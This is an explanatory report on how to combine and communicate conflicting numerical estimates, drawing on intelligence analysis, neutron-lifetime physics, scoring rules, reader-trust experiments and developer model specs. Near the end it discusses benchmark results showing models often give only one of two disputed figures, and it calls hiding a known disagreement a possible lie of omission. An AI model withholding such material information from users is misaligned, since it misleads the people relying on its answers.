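Many people dislike acting on a number put together in this way. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a finding by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Offered one urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles and another with an unknown mixture, people will often pay extra to bet on red from the known urn. But they will also pay extra to bet on black from it, which implies they think red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and that is impossible. The same discomfort may make an estimate more cautious when advisers disagree, and could partly explain why a president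 settled on 50 percent after hearing from a group whose estimates centred on 80 percent.

### When the separate figures still matter

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay doubts that Obama settled on 50/50 at all, and quotes the same complaint about disguised uncertainty as evidence. Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and if the percentages disguised that uncertainty, another percentage would not have helped him much. But Friedman and Zeckhauser have the better argument here, because Obama still had to choose between acting and waiting, and that choice depended on how likely bin Laden was to be there, whether or not anyone put a number on it.

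The individual estimates are still useful, though. The urn calculation suits analysts who interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose two analysts both start from even odds, and each then finds separate evidence that favours bin Laden's presence by four to one. Each will report 80 percent, so the average will also be 80 percent. Someone who combined the evidence would get odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. To know which calculation applies, an official has to see what evidence each analyst relied on.

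Friedman and Zeckhauser note that their discussion covers yes-or-no questions, and that broader questions need to be broken down into several of these. Averaging conflicting estimates of a quantity can hide a serious risk. Suppose that during the missile dispute, an official in June 1961 gave equal weight to the Army and Navy's "few" launchers and the Air Force's 120 or more, and believed that the real danger began at 100. The average count is about 62, well below that threshold. But the chance of at least 100 launchers is almost zero if the Army and Navy are right and almost 100 percent if the Air Force is right, so the combined chance is about 50 percent. A model that combines conflicting figures for someone making a decision should therefore combine the probabilities of crossing the threshold that matters, and it needs the separate figures to do that.

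Drawing on nearly 400 declassified estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that intelligence analysts should try to assess uncertainty rather than eliminate it. The defence secretary's 1961 request for the narrowest possible range is an example of the pressure analysts face.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also propose a more useful meaning for confidence, which is how far an estimate might move in response to new information. They call this responsiveness. Suppose the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 60 percent. If another week of surveillance could move it to 95 or 10 percent, waiting may be worth the risk. If it could move the estimate by only a few points, there is little reason to wait. Because the same probability can call for different decisions, they would give officials one probability and one statement of responsiveness.

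### Confidence levels that nobody explained

Agencies have used "confidence" to mean several things. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) observes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define it. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released five years after its research ended, confidence in the 1950s referred to the margin of error on an estimated number, such as a figure for Soviet industrial production. The paper also describes a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency gave a percentage for the probability of each judgement and a letter for confidence in the sources. The agency soon dropped the experiment, and later estimates conflated the two.

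By the early 2000s, intelligence estimates often stated confidence levels without defining them, as the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction did. Readers couldn't tell whether "high confidence" meant that a claim was very probable, that its sources were good, or both.

The September 2001 attacks and the 2002 estimate led Congress to require, in 2004, that reviewers check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it, but still didn't define "confidence". Most agencies agreed to use the labels "high", "moderate" and "low", but not on the criteria for each. All of them put the quality of the sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, so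 two agencies could use different tests for "moderate confidence".

Analysts can express confidence in a judgment without saying how likely it is to be true. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* quotes an estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be technically able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. They gave no likelihood, so the judgment is compatible with both an 80 percent chance and a 99 percent chance, which could justify very different policies.

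After senior officials complained that such statements confused them, a deputy director at ODNI ordered in 2013 that the most important products state likelihood and confidence separately. This became the 2015 rule, but the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. The university paper asks readers whether they would prefer to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave things alone.

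Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. The paper gives the example of a country that "almost certainly" will invade its neighbour tomorrow, a judgement in which the analysts have "low confidence", and calls the combination nonsensical. Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness helps to explain why. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that new information might lead to, each weighted by its chance. If an invasion is 97 percent likely, new information can bring the figure down to 50 percent at most 6 percent of the time, even if it proves the invasion certain in every other case:

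0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%

Analysts who estimate a probability of 97 percent but expect that estimate to change a lot should lower it instead of adding a warning.

When a language model adds "moderate confidence" to a figure, its reader has the same difficulty and can't tell what the label is based on. It is more useful to give the reason, such as "Only one laboratory has measured this", because the reader can then judge how much the figure might change when a second laboratory measures it.

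## Choosing between one number, a range and separate figures

Physicists and meta-analysts usually publish one pooled figure, while intelligence agencies print dissenting figures beside the main one. These professions differ on whether there is one true value, how far to trust the stated margins of error, whether the reader can use more than one figure, and who is harmed if the figure is wrong. Neither practice suits every question, so a language model has to work out these points each time.

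### Where the professions part

According to Merkatas and colleagues, results scatter too widely either because the experiments measure different things or because their stated errors are too small. Physicists usually assume the errors are too small, since a neutron has only one mean lifetime, while meta-analysts usually assume the studies measure different things, since a drug's effect can differ between hospitals. Baker and Jackson (2013) report in *Meta-analysis inside and outside particle physics* that the two fields developed with almost no contact. They compared the fields' methods statistically and concluded that random effects would be useful in particle physics too. Intelligence analysts face both situations. The Soviet Union had a definite number of launchers in 1961, but the number it would have in 1963 still depended on decisions in Moscow.

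Stated errors deserve only limited trust in any field. In 1999 the HUST laboratory in China published a gravitational constant of 6.6699 ± 0.0007, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². It later corrected for the air that its heavy masses displaced and for their uneven density, and got 6.6723 ± 0.0009, a change of more than three times the original stated error. Physicists respond to such problems by enlarging the stated errors of all the results. National measurement laboratories, which check each other by measuring the same sample, are more cautious. Possolo, Koepke and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, advise that no value should dominate an average merely because its stated error is small. Like Cochrane, they don't think a result should be excluded only because it is far from the others.

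Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the results share, and it may not be clear whether they share one. In *Averaging Results with Theory Uncertainties*, Porter (2008) takes a cautious approach to uncertainties that come from theory. If ten equally weighted results could each be biased by 1 second, he keeps the full 1-second uncertainty in the average, whereas treating the biases as random would reduce it to 0.3 seconds. A model should be just as cautious when it finds ten population estimates based on one old census.

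Physicists can use separate figures because they can run a calculation once with each value. A doctor can use them if she knows which trials resemble her patients. President Obama needed a single probability when deciding on a raid, but he also needed to know the evidence behind the differing estimates. Someone checking a quiz answer may need only one figure.

A wrong figure seldom harms the people who chose it. A bad neutron average wastes other physicists' time, a bad meta-analysis can harm patients, and taxpayers pay for weapons built to match missiles that don't exist. When a language model chooses the figure, the harm falls on a user who may not know that there were other figures.

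### One gap, three answers

The choice of method can matter more than the data. The table shows three ways to combine the beam average for the neutron lifetime (888.1 ± 2.0 seconds) with the magnetic-bottle average (877.8 ± 0.3 seconds).

| Method | Result (s) | 90% interval (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean with scale factor | 878.0 ± 1.5 | 875.5–880.5 |
| Plain average | 883.0 ± 1.0 | 881.3–884.6 |
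| Equal mixture | peaks at 877.8 and 888.1 | 877.4–890.7 |

The weighted mean gives the beam measurements only 2 percent of the weight. The plain average gives the two methods equal weight. It is about 5 seconds from each method's own average, and its interval includes neither. Only the mixture keeps both values, but it isn't a single number.

Precision weighting assumes that both groups measured the same thing and stated their errors correctly. It multiplies their two bell curves together, which gives a bell curve that is narrower than either and centred nearer the more precise result. The scale factor then widens this curve without moving its centre.

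A mixture, also called a linear pool, adds the curves instead:

f(x) = w × f₁(x) + (1 − w) × f₂(x)

Here f₁ is the curve for the bottles, f₂ is the curve for the beams, and w is the weight on the bottles, which one can read as the probability that they are right. With w = ½, each curve contributes half the total probability, but the bottle peak is nearly seven times as tall because its curve is much narrower. The chance that the lifetime is between 880 and 884 seconds, a range between the two peaks, is only about 1 percent.

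Mixtures do badly when sources differ only by chance. If two good measurements give 877 ± 1 and 879 ± 1, precision weighting gives 878 ± 0.7, which is right if the stated errors are right. An equal mixture has the same centre but a standard deviation of 1.4, so it is less certain than either measurement alone. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) cites a proof that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, and shows that mixing tends to spread forecasts out. This spreading helps when the original forecasts are too narrow, which is a good reason to reserve mixing for estimates that disagree by more than their stated errors can explain.

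A language model also shouldn't reduce a mixture to its mean. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 1981 finding that weighted averaging is unsatisfactory when estimates lie far apart, as early expert estimates of climate change did. Suppose someone gives the bottle average a 60 percent chance of being right. The mean of her mixture is 881.9 seconds, which is the best single guess if the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error. The median is 878.1 seconds, which is the best guess if the penalty grows in proportion to the error. For a single number, the median is usually the safer choice because it stays close to one of the two averages.

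### Where the weights come from

New evidence should change equal starting weights. The electron-counting beam experiment in Japan measured 877.2 seconds, with an error of about 4 seconds. This is close to the bottle value but 2.3 combined errors below the beam value, so under the bell-curve formula the result is about 14 times as probable if the bottle value is right as it is if the beam value is right. The weight on the bottle value therefore rises from 50 to 93 percent.

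The order of mixing and updating matters. If someone updates the bottle and beam estimates separately and then mixes them equally, the weights stay at 50/50 and the Japanese result has little effect. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this inconsistency in general terms. Multiplying the curves avoids it, but if A and B can't both happen, pooling the experts' probabilities for "A or B" can then give a different answer from pooling A and B separately and adding them. No formula avoids both problems. A model should therefore mix first and then let new evidence shift the weights.

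A second independent check comes from the early universe. Neutrons that hadn't decayed within the first minutes ended up in helium, so the amount of helium depends on the neutron's lifetime. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from a new measurement of helium in distant galaxies, assuming no unknown physics interfered. This favours the bottle value over the beam value by a further factor of about 11, which leaves the beam value with a less than 1 percent chance of being correct.

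Those odds are correct only if the stated errors are accurate, and the history of such errors doesn't justify assuming that they are. If the real errors of both checks are twice as large, the chance that the beams are right is about 20 percent. The evidence still favours the bottles, but a reader would treat a 20 percent chance quite differently from a 1 percent chance.

### Scoring an interval

Statisticians have a way to decide whether that chance is worth a wider interval. The interval score charges for width and for misses. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) sets it out for an interval from l to u when the true value is y:

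score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

Lower scores are better, and the distance is zero if the interval contains y. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20, so a miss adds 20 points to the score for every second between y and the interval.

Take two 90 percent intervals for the neutron lifetime, 876 to 880 and 876 to 891 seconds, and suppose that the true value is either 878 or 888. The wide interval contains both, so it always scores 15. The narrow one scores 4 if the truth is 878. If the truth is 888, it misses by 8 seconds and scores 4 + 20 × 8 = 164. With a probability p that the truth is 888, its expected score is

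4 + 160p

The narrow interval's expected score is below the wide interval's score of 15 only if p is less than 11/160, or about 7 percent. If the stated errors of the two independent checks are right, the narrow interval is clearly better. If those errors are half what they should be, p is about 20 percent and the narrow interval's expected score is 36, more than twice the wide interval's.

Because of the factor of 2/α, raising the upper limit by 1 second adds 1 point to the penalty but removes 20 whenever the truth lies beyond it. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher value falls to 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the interval with the best expected score leaves 5 percent on each side, as an honest central 90 percent interval should. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call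 a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe.

In the table, the interval from the weighted mean scores 5 if the true value is 878 and 155 if it is 888. The interval from the mixture scores 13 in both cases. The interval from the plain average scores poorly in both cases, at about 70.

A fixed penalty for misses is convenient, but errors in one direction often do more harm than errors in the other. If a figure that is too low does nine times as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount, the best single number is the one with a 90 percent chance of being high enough. For an equal mixture of the two lifetimes, that is 889.8 seconds, although the most probable value is 877.8.

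### What calibration leaves open

Calibration describes a model's intervals over many questions, so it can't determine which interval to give for the neutron's lifetime. A model could give 876 to 880 seconds, be wrong, and still be perfectly calibrated if its intervals on other questions contained the true value often enough.

Calibration also does not guarantee useful answers. A forecaster who gives the same range for every January day, based on past Januaries, can be calibrated without looking at a weather map. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore aim for forecasts that are calibrated and, given that, as narrow as possible. The interval score combines both criteria.

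Even a good interval can hide a disagreement between sources. The equal mixture has the same 90 percent interval, 877.4 to 890.7 seconds, as a single bell curve. But the chance of a lifetime between 880 and 884 seconds is about one in three under the bell curve and one in a hundred under the mixture. Scoring the intervals or testing their coverage can't distinguish the two, and a reader who sees only the interval will probably picture the bell curve.

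Reporting the peaks separately is also more precise. The shortest region that holds 90 percent of the mixture has two pieces, 877.1 to 878.5 and 885.4 to 890.8 seconds. Together they are about half as wide as the single interval.

### Whether the gap matters to the reader

A disagreement between sources matters only if it can affect what the reader does or concludes, and its importance can change over time. For example, the predicted share of ordinary matter that became helium rises roughly as the neutron lifetime to the power 0.73. Using the beam measurement of that lifetime instead of the bottle measurement raises the predicted share from about 24.7 to 24.9 percent.

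That shift of 0.2 percentage points is smaller than the error of about 0.3 points on the Particle Data Group's recommended value for the helium share, so a cosmologist comparing theory with that value could have used either lifetime. The new helium measurement has an error of 0.13 points. The shift is 1.6 times that error, so the choice of lifetime now affects the comparison, and the cosmologist needs both lifetimes even though the neutron data haven't changed.

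### A procedure

Measurement laboratories already have a written procedure for results that disagree. The decision tree of Possolo and colleagues uses three statistical tests: whether the results scatter more than their errors allow, whether they are lopsided, and whether they follow a bell curve. The answers lead to one of five methods of averaging. All five give a single consensus value, though the laboratories also publish each participant's distance from it. A model needs a procedure that can end in separate figures, and it has to take the reader into account. Once it has checked what each figure measures, it can go through these steps in order:

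1. If one figure has replaced another, give the current one.
2. Work out the reader's answer with each remaining figure. If the difference can't affect the decision, give one number, rounded to suit.
3. If the figures form one cluster but scatter more than their errors allow, give a central value and a range wide enough to cover the scatter.
4. If the figures fall into clusters that match a method, a definition or an institution, give each cluster's figure with its label.

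A model can simply pool figures that agree within their errors. When step 4 applies and the reader also needs a number for a calculation, the model can first give the figure from the better-supported cluster, which for the neutron lifetime is the bottle measurements.

Steps 3 and 4 can be hard to tell apart because small sets of numbers often split neatly by chance. If two methods produce two figures each and the method makes no difference, there is still a one in three chance that both figures from one method will be higher than both from the other. With only four figures, a model therefore needs some independent reason to attribute the split to the method. The eight bottle results for the neutron are more convincing, because their clean split between material walls and magnetic traps would occur by chance, in one direction or the other, only 1 time in 28.

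A model should also choose its method before it sees which answer looks best. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) describes a free online tool that offers three ways to combine results, including random effects and the linear pool. It warns that trying all three and keeping the one that matches one's expectations would be "statistical malpractice". Running several methods to see how much the choice affects the result is fine, and Koepke and colleagues do this themselves.

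### Three everyday questions

Suppose someone asks how high Mount Everest is. A search may turn up 8,844.43 metres, from a 2005 Chinese survey that measured the rock under the snow, and 8,848 metres, the height with snow that Nepal used for decades. In 2020 the two governments jointly announced a height of 8,848.86 metres, including the snow, so the procedure stops at step 1 with one number. Before 2020, it would have stopped at step 2 for most people, because "about 8,850 metres" would have been enough for them, and continued to step 4 for a surveyor.

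Suppose someone asks how many people live in a city that hasn't held a census for 20 years, and three agencies estimate 4.1, 4.4 and 4.7 million, each with a stated error of 0.1 million. No figure is out of date, and the estimates form one evenly spread cluster, but they vary three times as much as the stated errors would lead us to expect. Calculating the error from this scatter, and allowing for there being only three estimates, gives a 90 percent interval of 3.9 to 4.9 million. The answer is "about 4.4 million, probably between 3.9 and 4.9 million". If the person only wants to know whether the city has more than 2 million people, the range is unnecessary.

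Suppose the police say 40,000 people joined a demonstration and the organisers say 150,000. The model should first check whether one figure is the crowd at its peak and the other is everyone who came during the day, in which case both may be right. If they measure the same thing, the model should give both figures and name their sources, since each source may have an interest in its own number. Nobody has defended the average of 95,000, and "between 40,000 and 150,000" leaves out who gave which figure. If independent researchers counted 45,000 from aerial photographs, the model can lead with that.

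### How much the procedure leaves to judgement

These steps leave the hard decisions open. One careful person could apply them to the eight bottle results, see a single cluster and report the official 878.3 seconds with a range, while another could see two clusters and report 877.8 seconds for the magnetic traps and 880.0 for the bottles with material walls. The 1-in-28 calculation doesn't settle which reading is right, because physicists chose that way of dividing the results after seeing them. Possolo and colleagues quote a review that found no satisfactory universal method for combining very few studies, which they take to mean fewer than about ten. A model answering an ordinary question will seldom have as many as ten.

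Labels can also go out of date. "Beam" and "bottle" described the neutron dispute well until the Japanese result, which *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) dates to the end of 2024. The cluster at 888 seconds now consists of beam experiments that count protons, so a model that attributes that value to beam experiments in general describes the division incorrectly.

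Stricter rules would make users of the procedure disagree less, but would hide some of the judgement inside the rules. The Particle Data Group describes its cut-off for imprecise results as "arbitrarily chosen", and that cut-off now determines whether the main beam result counts towards the scale factor. Possolo and colleagues offer their tree as a guide and leave the final choice to the scientists who run each comparison. That works because those scientists know their field and have to defend the choice in a published report. Users often don't tell a language model why they want a number, so its answer at step 2 will sometimes be a guess. When it's unclear whether the gap matters, the model should assume that it might. An unneeded second figure takes the reader a few seconds to read, while someone who needed it and didn't get it has no way of noticing that it's missing.

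## Wording the answer

Once a model has chosen which figures to give, it has to phrase them so that readers understand how uncertain the figures are. Many communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Experiments suggest that the loss of trust depends mostly on the wording, and that a numerical range reduces trust much less than a vague warning does.

### Ranges and vague warnings

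The main evidence comes from five experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the people who wrote the report it came from.

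| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the range, but the drop in their trust in the number was not statistically significant. The vague warning lowered trust by one point. Across the four online experiments combined, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations of readers' ratings, and the warning reduced it by 0.55. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 71 percent of readers who saw the number alone trusted it more than the average reader who saw the warning did. For the range, the share is 56 percent.

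The numerical range contained information that the verbal warning left out, so comparing them doesn't test only the difference between numbers and words. Someone who reads only that a figure could be higher or lower has to guess by how much, and may guess too high.

The second experiment tested whether the size of the uncertainty mattered. Some readers saw a range half or twice as wide as the original, and others saw "slightly" or "a lot" instead of "somewhat". Neither change clearly affected how uncertain the number seemed, probably because readers couldn't tell whether 71,000 unemployed people either way was a lot. A model can help by explaining what a range means for the question. In the third experiment, for example, the reported fall in unemployment was 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. A model could add that unemployment very probably fell but that the fall may have been tiny,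 since few readers will work that out from the brackets.

Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the number seem less certain, and neither did "around" in the fourth experiment. In the third experiment, giving a range without a central figure, or writing ±99,000, reduced trust by roughly a third of a standard deviation, while giving a central figure followed by its range did not significantly reduce it. This effect of the ± sign disappeared in the fourth experiment, so the only well-established advantage is that of a figure followed by its range over a vague warning.

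The fourth experiment used a politically contested number, net migration to Britain from the European Union. People hostile to immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but the range and the warning affected them no differently from anyone else. The fifth took place in a live BBC News article, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate that had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 percent. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust. A good answer would state that the reported rise may have been only sampling error, since the range includes the earlier 3.8 percent.

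Other studies have mostly found similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. Older results are less consistent. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25–49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

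People should trust an uncertain number less, so lower trust isn't always a bad result. A vague warning is a problem because it reduces trust by about the same amount whether the possible error is large or small.

### Experts who contradict each other

People accept a range from one source more easily than two sources that conflict. Smithson (1999) found in *Conflict aversion* that people preferred two sources who gave the same imprecise message to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other, even when both pairs supplied equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, however, their preferences split almost evenly.

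Professionals also react to disagreement among experts, though not always in the same direction. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, studied how American insurers price risks. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was precise. They tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on an imprecise estimate, but less for house fires.

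People may dislike conflicting estimates only when they can compare them with an imprecise one. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, offered people a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble for a larger sum. In some gambles, one source put the chance of winning at 25 percent and another put it at 75 percent. In others, the chance was given as a range from 25 to 75 percent. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which appears to describe the same research, reports no difference in how people treated the two kinds of gamble when the alternative was a certain sum. But when people chose between a conflicting gamble and an equivalent imprecise one, they overwhelmingly chose the imprecise one.

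Chatbot users usually see one answer, not two wordings side by side, so fear of putting readers off is a weak reason to hide a disagreement. A more serious risk is that readers will turn the conflict into a range, as the gamblers seem to have done. Readers who are told that a neutron lasts 878 or 888 seconds on average may conclude that the answer is probably about 883. A short addition can prevent this, such as "one of the two methods is probably wrong".

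*Decision making under conflictive uncertainty* suggests that people may dislike conflict between sources partly because it makes the sources seem less credible. If so, explaining that two agencies counted different things should help, because then neither looks careless.

These people were judging reports, news articles, experts and gambles, and they may react differently to a machine. When a chatbot answers "I'm not certain, but about 878 seconds", the doubt could be about its memory or about the physics. A reader can settle doubt about the chatbot's memory by looking the figure up, but that won't settle doubt about the physics, because the experiments disagree. The answer should therefore name what is uncertain by saying "I haven't checked this figure" or "the experiments disagree".

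### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but thought many of the new examples were too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

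The edition from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025), contains explicit rules for numbers, some of which may since have been removed. Under these rules, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. It should use ordinary phrases such as "I think", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals for its own uncertainty unless someone asks for them. When it is unsure of a quantity, it should round the number, use words like "about", and give a range where appropriate. For example, OpenAI accepts "over 100" or "100-150" as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but rejects "127".

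The reader experiments only partly support these rules. OpenAI allows ranges for quantities, and ranges worked well in the experiments. But "about" may not convey much uncertainty unless the number is also visibly round, since readers took "around 101,000" to be as certain as "101,000".

An example in the same edition, about the population of Paraguay, shows how easily a disagreement between sources can be mistaken for a change over time. OpenAI's approved answer, after a web search, is "approximately 6,972,807" in January 2025, based on United Nations data. OpenAI rejects 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14 percent higher, and Paraguay would have had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to reach it, faster than almost any country does. The sources must also disagree about the 2022 population. The approved answer omits that disagreement and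 gives seven digits after the word "approximately". A better answer would be "About 7 million by UN estimates, although the 2022 census counted only 6.1 million."

OpenAI's list of the causes of uncertainty covers gaps in a model's knowledge, old information, unclear requests, questions nobody can answer and predictions, but not good sources that contradict each other. OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer first and a confident wrong one last. This gives little guidance on the neutron's lifetime, because nobody yet knows for certain which answer is right. It is also unclear whether the advice against confidence intervals covers a published error such as ± 0.4 seconds. It shouldn't, because that error describes the measurement's uncertainty, not the model's.

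The most useful rule for conflicting figures is OpenAI's rule against lies of omission, which covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that hides a large disagreement it knows about seems to break this rule, though someone still has to judge which disagreements are material.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should likewise be calibrated and open about their confidence. That principle doesn't settle what a model should do when its best estimate differs from an official one. In 2010, a model that preferred the bottle result left out of the official neutron lifetime average would have been closer to today's value. But a model can also be wrong, and the user may need the official figure even if it is flawed. The safest course is to give the official figure, name the body that published it, and then explain any reason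 to prefer another.

### The parts of a good answer

A full answer about the neutron could read:

> "A free neutron lasts about 878 seconds on average, according to experiments that trap neutrons in bottles. Experiments that count the protons from neutrons decaying in a beam give about 888. Nobody knows why the results differ. The bottle figure is more likely to be right, because a Japanese beam experiment that counts electrons and the amount of helium left over from the early universe both fit it better. The choice matters in precision physics, where it changes the predicted share of helium from 24.7 to 24.9 percent, but hardly anywhere else."

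The figure comes first because many people stop reading once they have it. If neither figure is clearly better, the first sentence should give both.

The answer should then say where each figure comes from. "Some sources" is too vague to check, but readers can search for "bottle experiments" or "the 2022 census". Naming the source also lets readers take its interests into account.

The reason two sources differ is often the most useful part of an answer, because it may show that both figures are right. It is also the part a model is most likely to make up. For example, "This is probably due to differences in methodology" sounds informative but would fit almost any pair of conflicting figures. If the cause is unknown, the answer should state that.

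After that, the model should state which figure it favours and on what evidence. It should do this even though leaving it out would look neutral, because the model is better placed than the reader to weigh the sources. Giving the evidence lets a reader who knows more than the model disagree with its choice.

The last part of the answer explains what would change if the other figure were right. Most people will learn from it that they don't need to worry about the difference, though a cosmologist may need to run her calculation once with each figure.

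### Matching the digits to the disagreement

The number of digits also conveys how certain a figure is. If an answer contains a single number for a disputed quantity, the last digit should be no finer than the disagreement. Measurements of the neutron lifetime differ by about 10 seconds, so "about 880 seconds" is reasonable, but "878.3 seconds" suggests that the sources agree to a tenth of a second.

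When an answer gives the figures separately, each can keep the digits that its own error justifies. The magnetic-bottle average for the neutron lifetime is 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds, and the beam average is better written as 888 ± 2 than as 888.1. Converting units shouldn't add digits either, so a lifetime of about 880 seconds becomes a little under 15 minutes rather than 14.67.

Rounding can also exaggerate a disagreement. NIST's value for the gravitational constant is 6.67387 and the French one is 6.67554, in the usual units. To three digits, these become 6.67 and 6.68, which makes the gap look six times as large as it is. To four digits, they become 6.674 and 6.676, which keeps the gap about right. A model should therefore compare the figures before rounding them.

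### One question, three readers

Suppose three people ask how long a free neutron lasts. The first has just read a magazine article and is curious.

- Weak: "The neutron's mean lifetime is 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, but sources vary and this value may be subject to revision."
- Good: "A little under 15 minutes, on average."

The weak answer contains a precise error that this reader can't use and a warning that omits how much the sources vary. The good answer is correct under either method, so it needs no warning.

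The second is a student who has to fill in a box marked "neutron lifetime (s)" before a simulation will run.

- Weak: "Estimates range from about 877 to 890 seconds, so the right value depends on which experiments you trust."
- Good: "Enter 878.3, the Particle Data Group's average of bottle experiments. Beam experiments give about 888, so run it again with that value if your result depends strongly on the lifetime."

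The weak answer is true, but it doesn't give the student a figure to enter. If a program fills in the box instead, even the good answer is unusable. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to give a program exactly the output it requires, without comment, which leaves no place for the second figure. Developers can solve this by adding a field for the source and another for notes.

The third is a physicist choosing an input for a new analysis.

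- Weak: "Around 880 seconds, although the beam and bottle methods give slightly different results."
- Good: "The Particle Data Group gives 878.3 ± 0.4 s from eight bottle results, with the error already multiplied by a scale factor of 1.8. Magnetic traps alone give 877.8 ± 0.3 and material bottles 880.0 ± 0.7. Proton-counting beams give 888.1 ± 2.0, which the group's average excludes. J-PARC's electron-counting beam gives 877.2, with an error of about 4. The cause of the conflict is unknown. I would use 878.3 and repeat the analysis with 888.1."

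"Slightly different" is the wrong phrase for a physicist, who would consider a gap of five standard errors enormous. She also needs to know that the error has already been enlarged by a scale factor, because otherwise she might enlarge it again.

### Keeping the disagreement to one clause

Chatbot users reasonably complain that constant caveats bury the answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March 2026 update that cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. The company's 2025 guidance also rejects an answer that only hedges. In that example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the model replies that it isn't sure, that it's hard to say and that everything is speculation.

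Attaching an empty warning to every answer annoys readers and makes it impossible for them to tell which answers deserve one. A second figure gives them specific information. In "About 878 seconds, though proton-counting beam experiments give 888", the added clause shows how large the disagreement is and where it comes from. "It is important to note that estimates may vary depending on the methodology used" is about twice as long as that clause and leaves out both facts.

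A clause that qualifies a number should be in the same sentence as the number. People copy single sentences into essays and spreadsheets and leave behind a caveat at the bottom of the page.

If an answer contains many figures with the same problem, one sentence can cover them all. A table of 20 national populations, for example, needs one line above it explaining that the figures are UN estimates and that recent censuses in some of the countries found fewer people, plus a mark beside each country where the difference is large.

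## Whether models mention that sources disagree

Careful wording helps only if a model mentions the second figure, and tests from 2024 to 2026 show that models often don't. A model that answers from memory may never have learned the second figure, or may fail to recall it. But a gap in memory can't explain why a model gives only one figure when its search results contain both.

### Recalling both figures from memory

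Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions to which sources give two different answers. The team looked for contradictions between obscure web pages of the kind that developers usually filter out of training data, and used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to turn the contradictions into questions. They then ran an automated search for independent support for both answers, and human reviewers removed faulty questions. About 13 percent of the candidates remained.

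The models had to answer without searching. GPT-5.6-Sol graded their responses and agreed with human graders on 90 to 93 percent of the responses the humans checked. The table shows how often some of the models gave both answers, only one, or neither. A response that endorsed a wrong figure counts as "neither".

| Model | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.2% | 2.4% |
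| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.1% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
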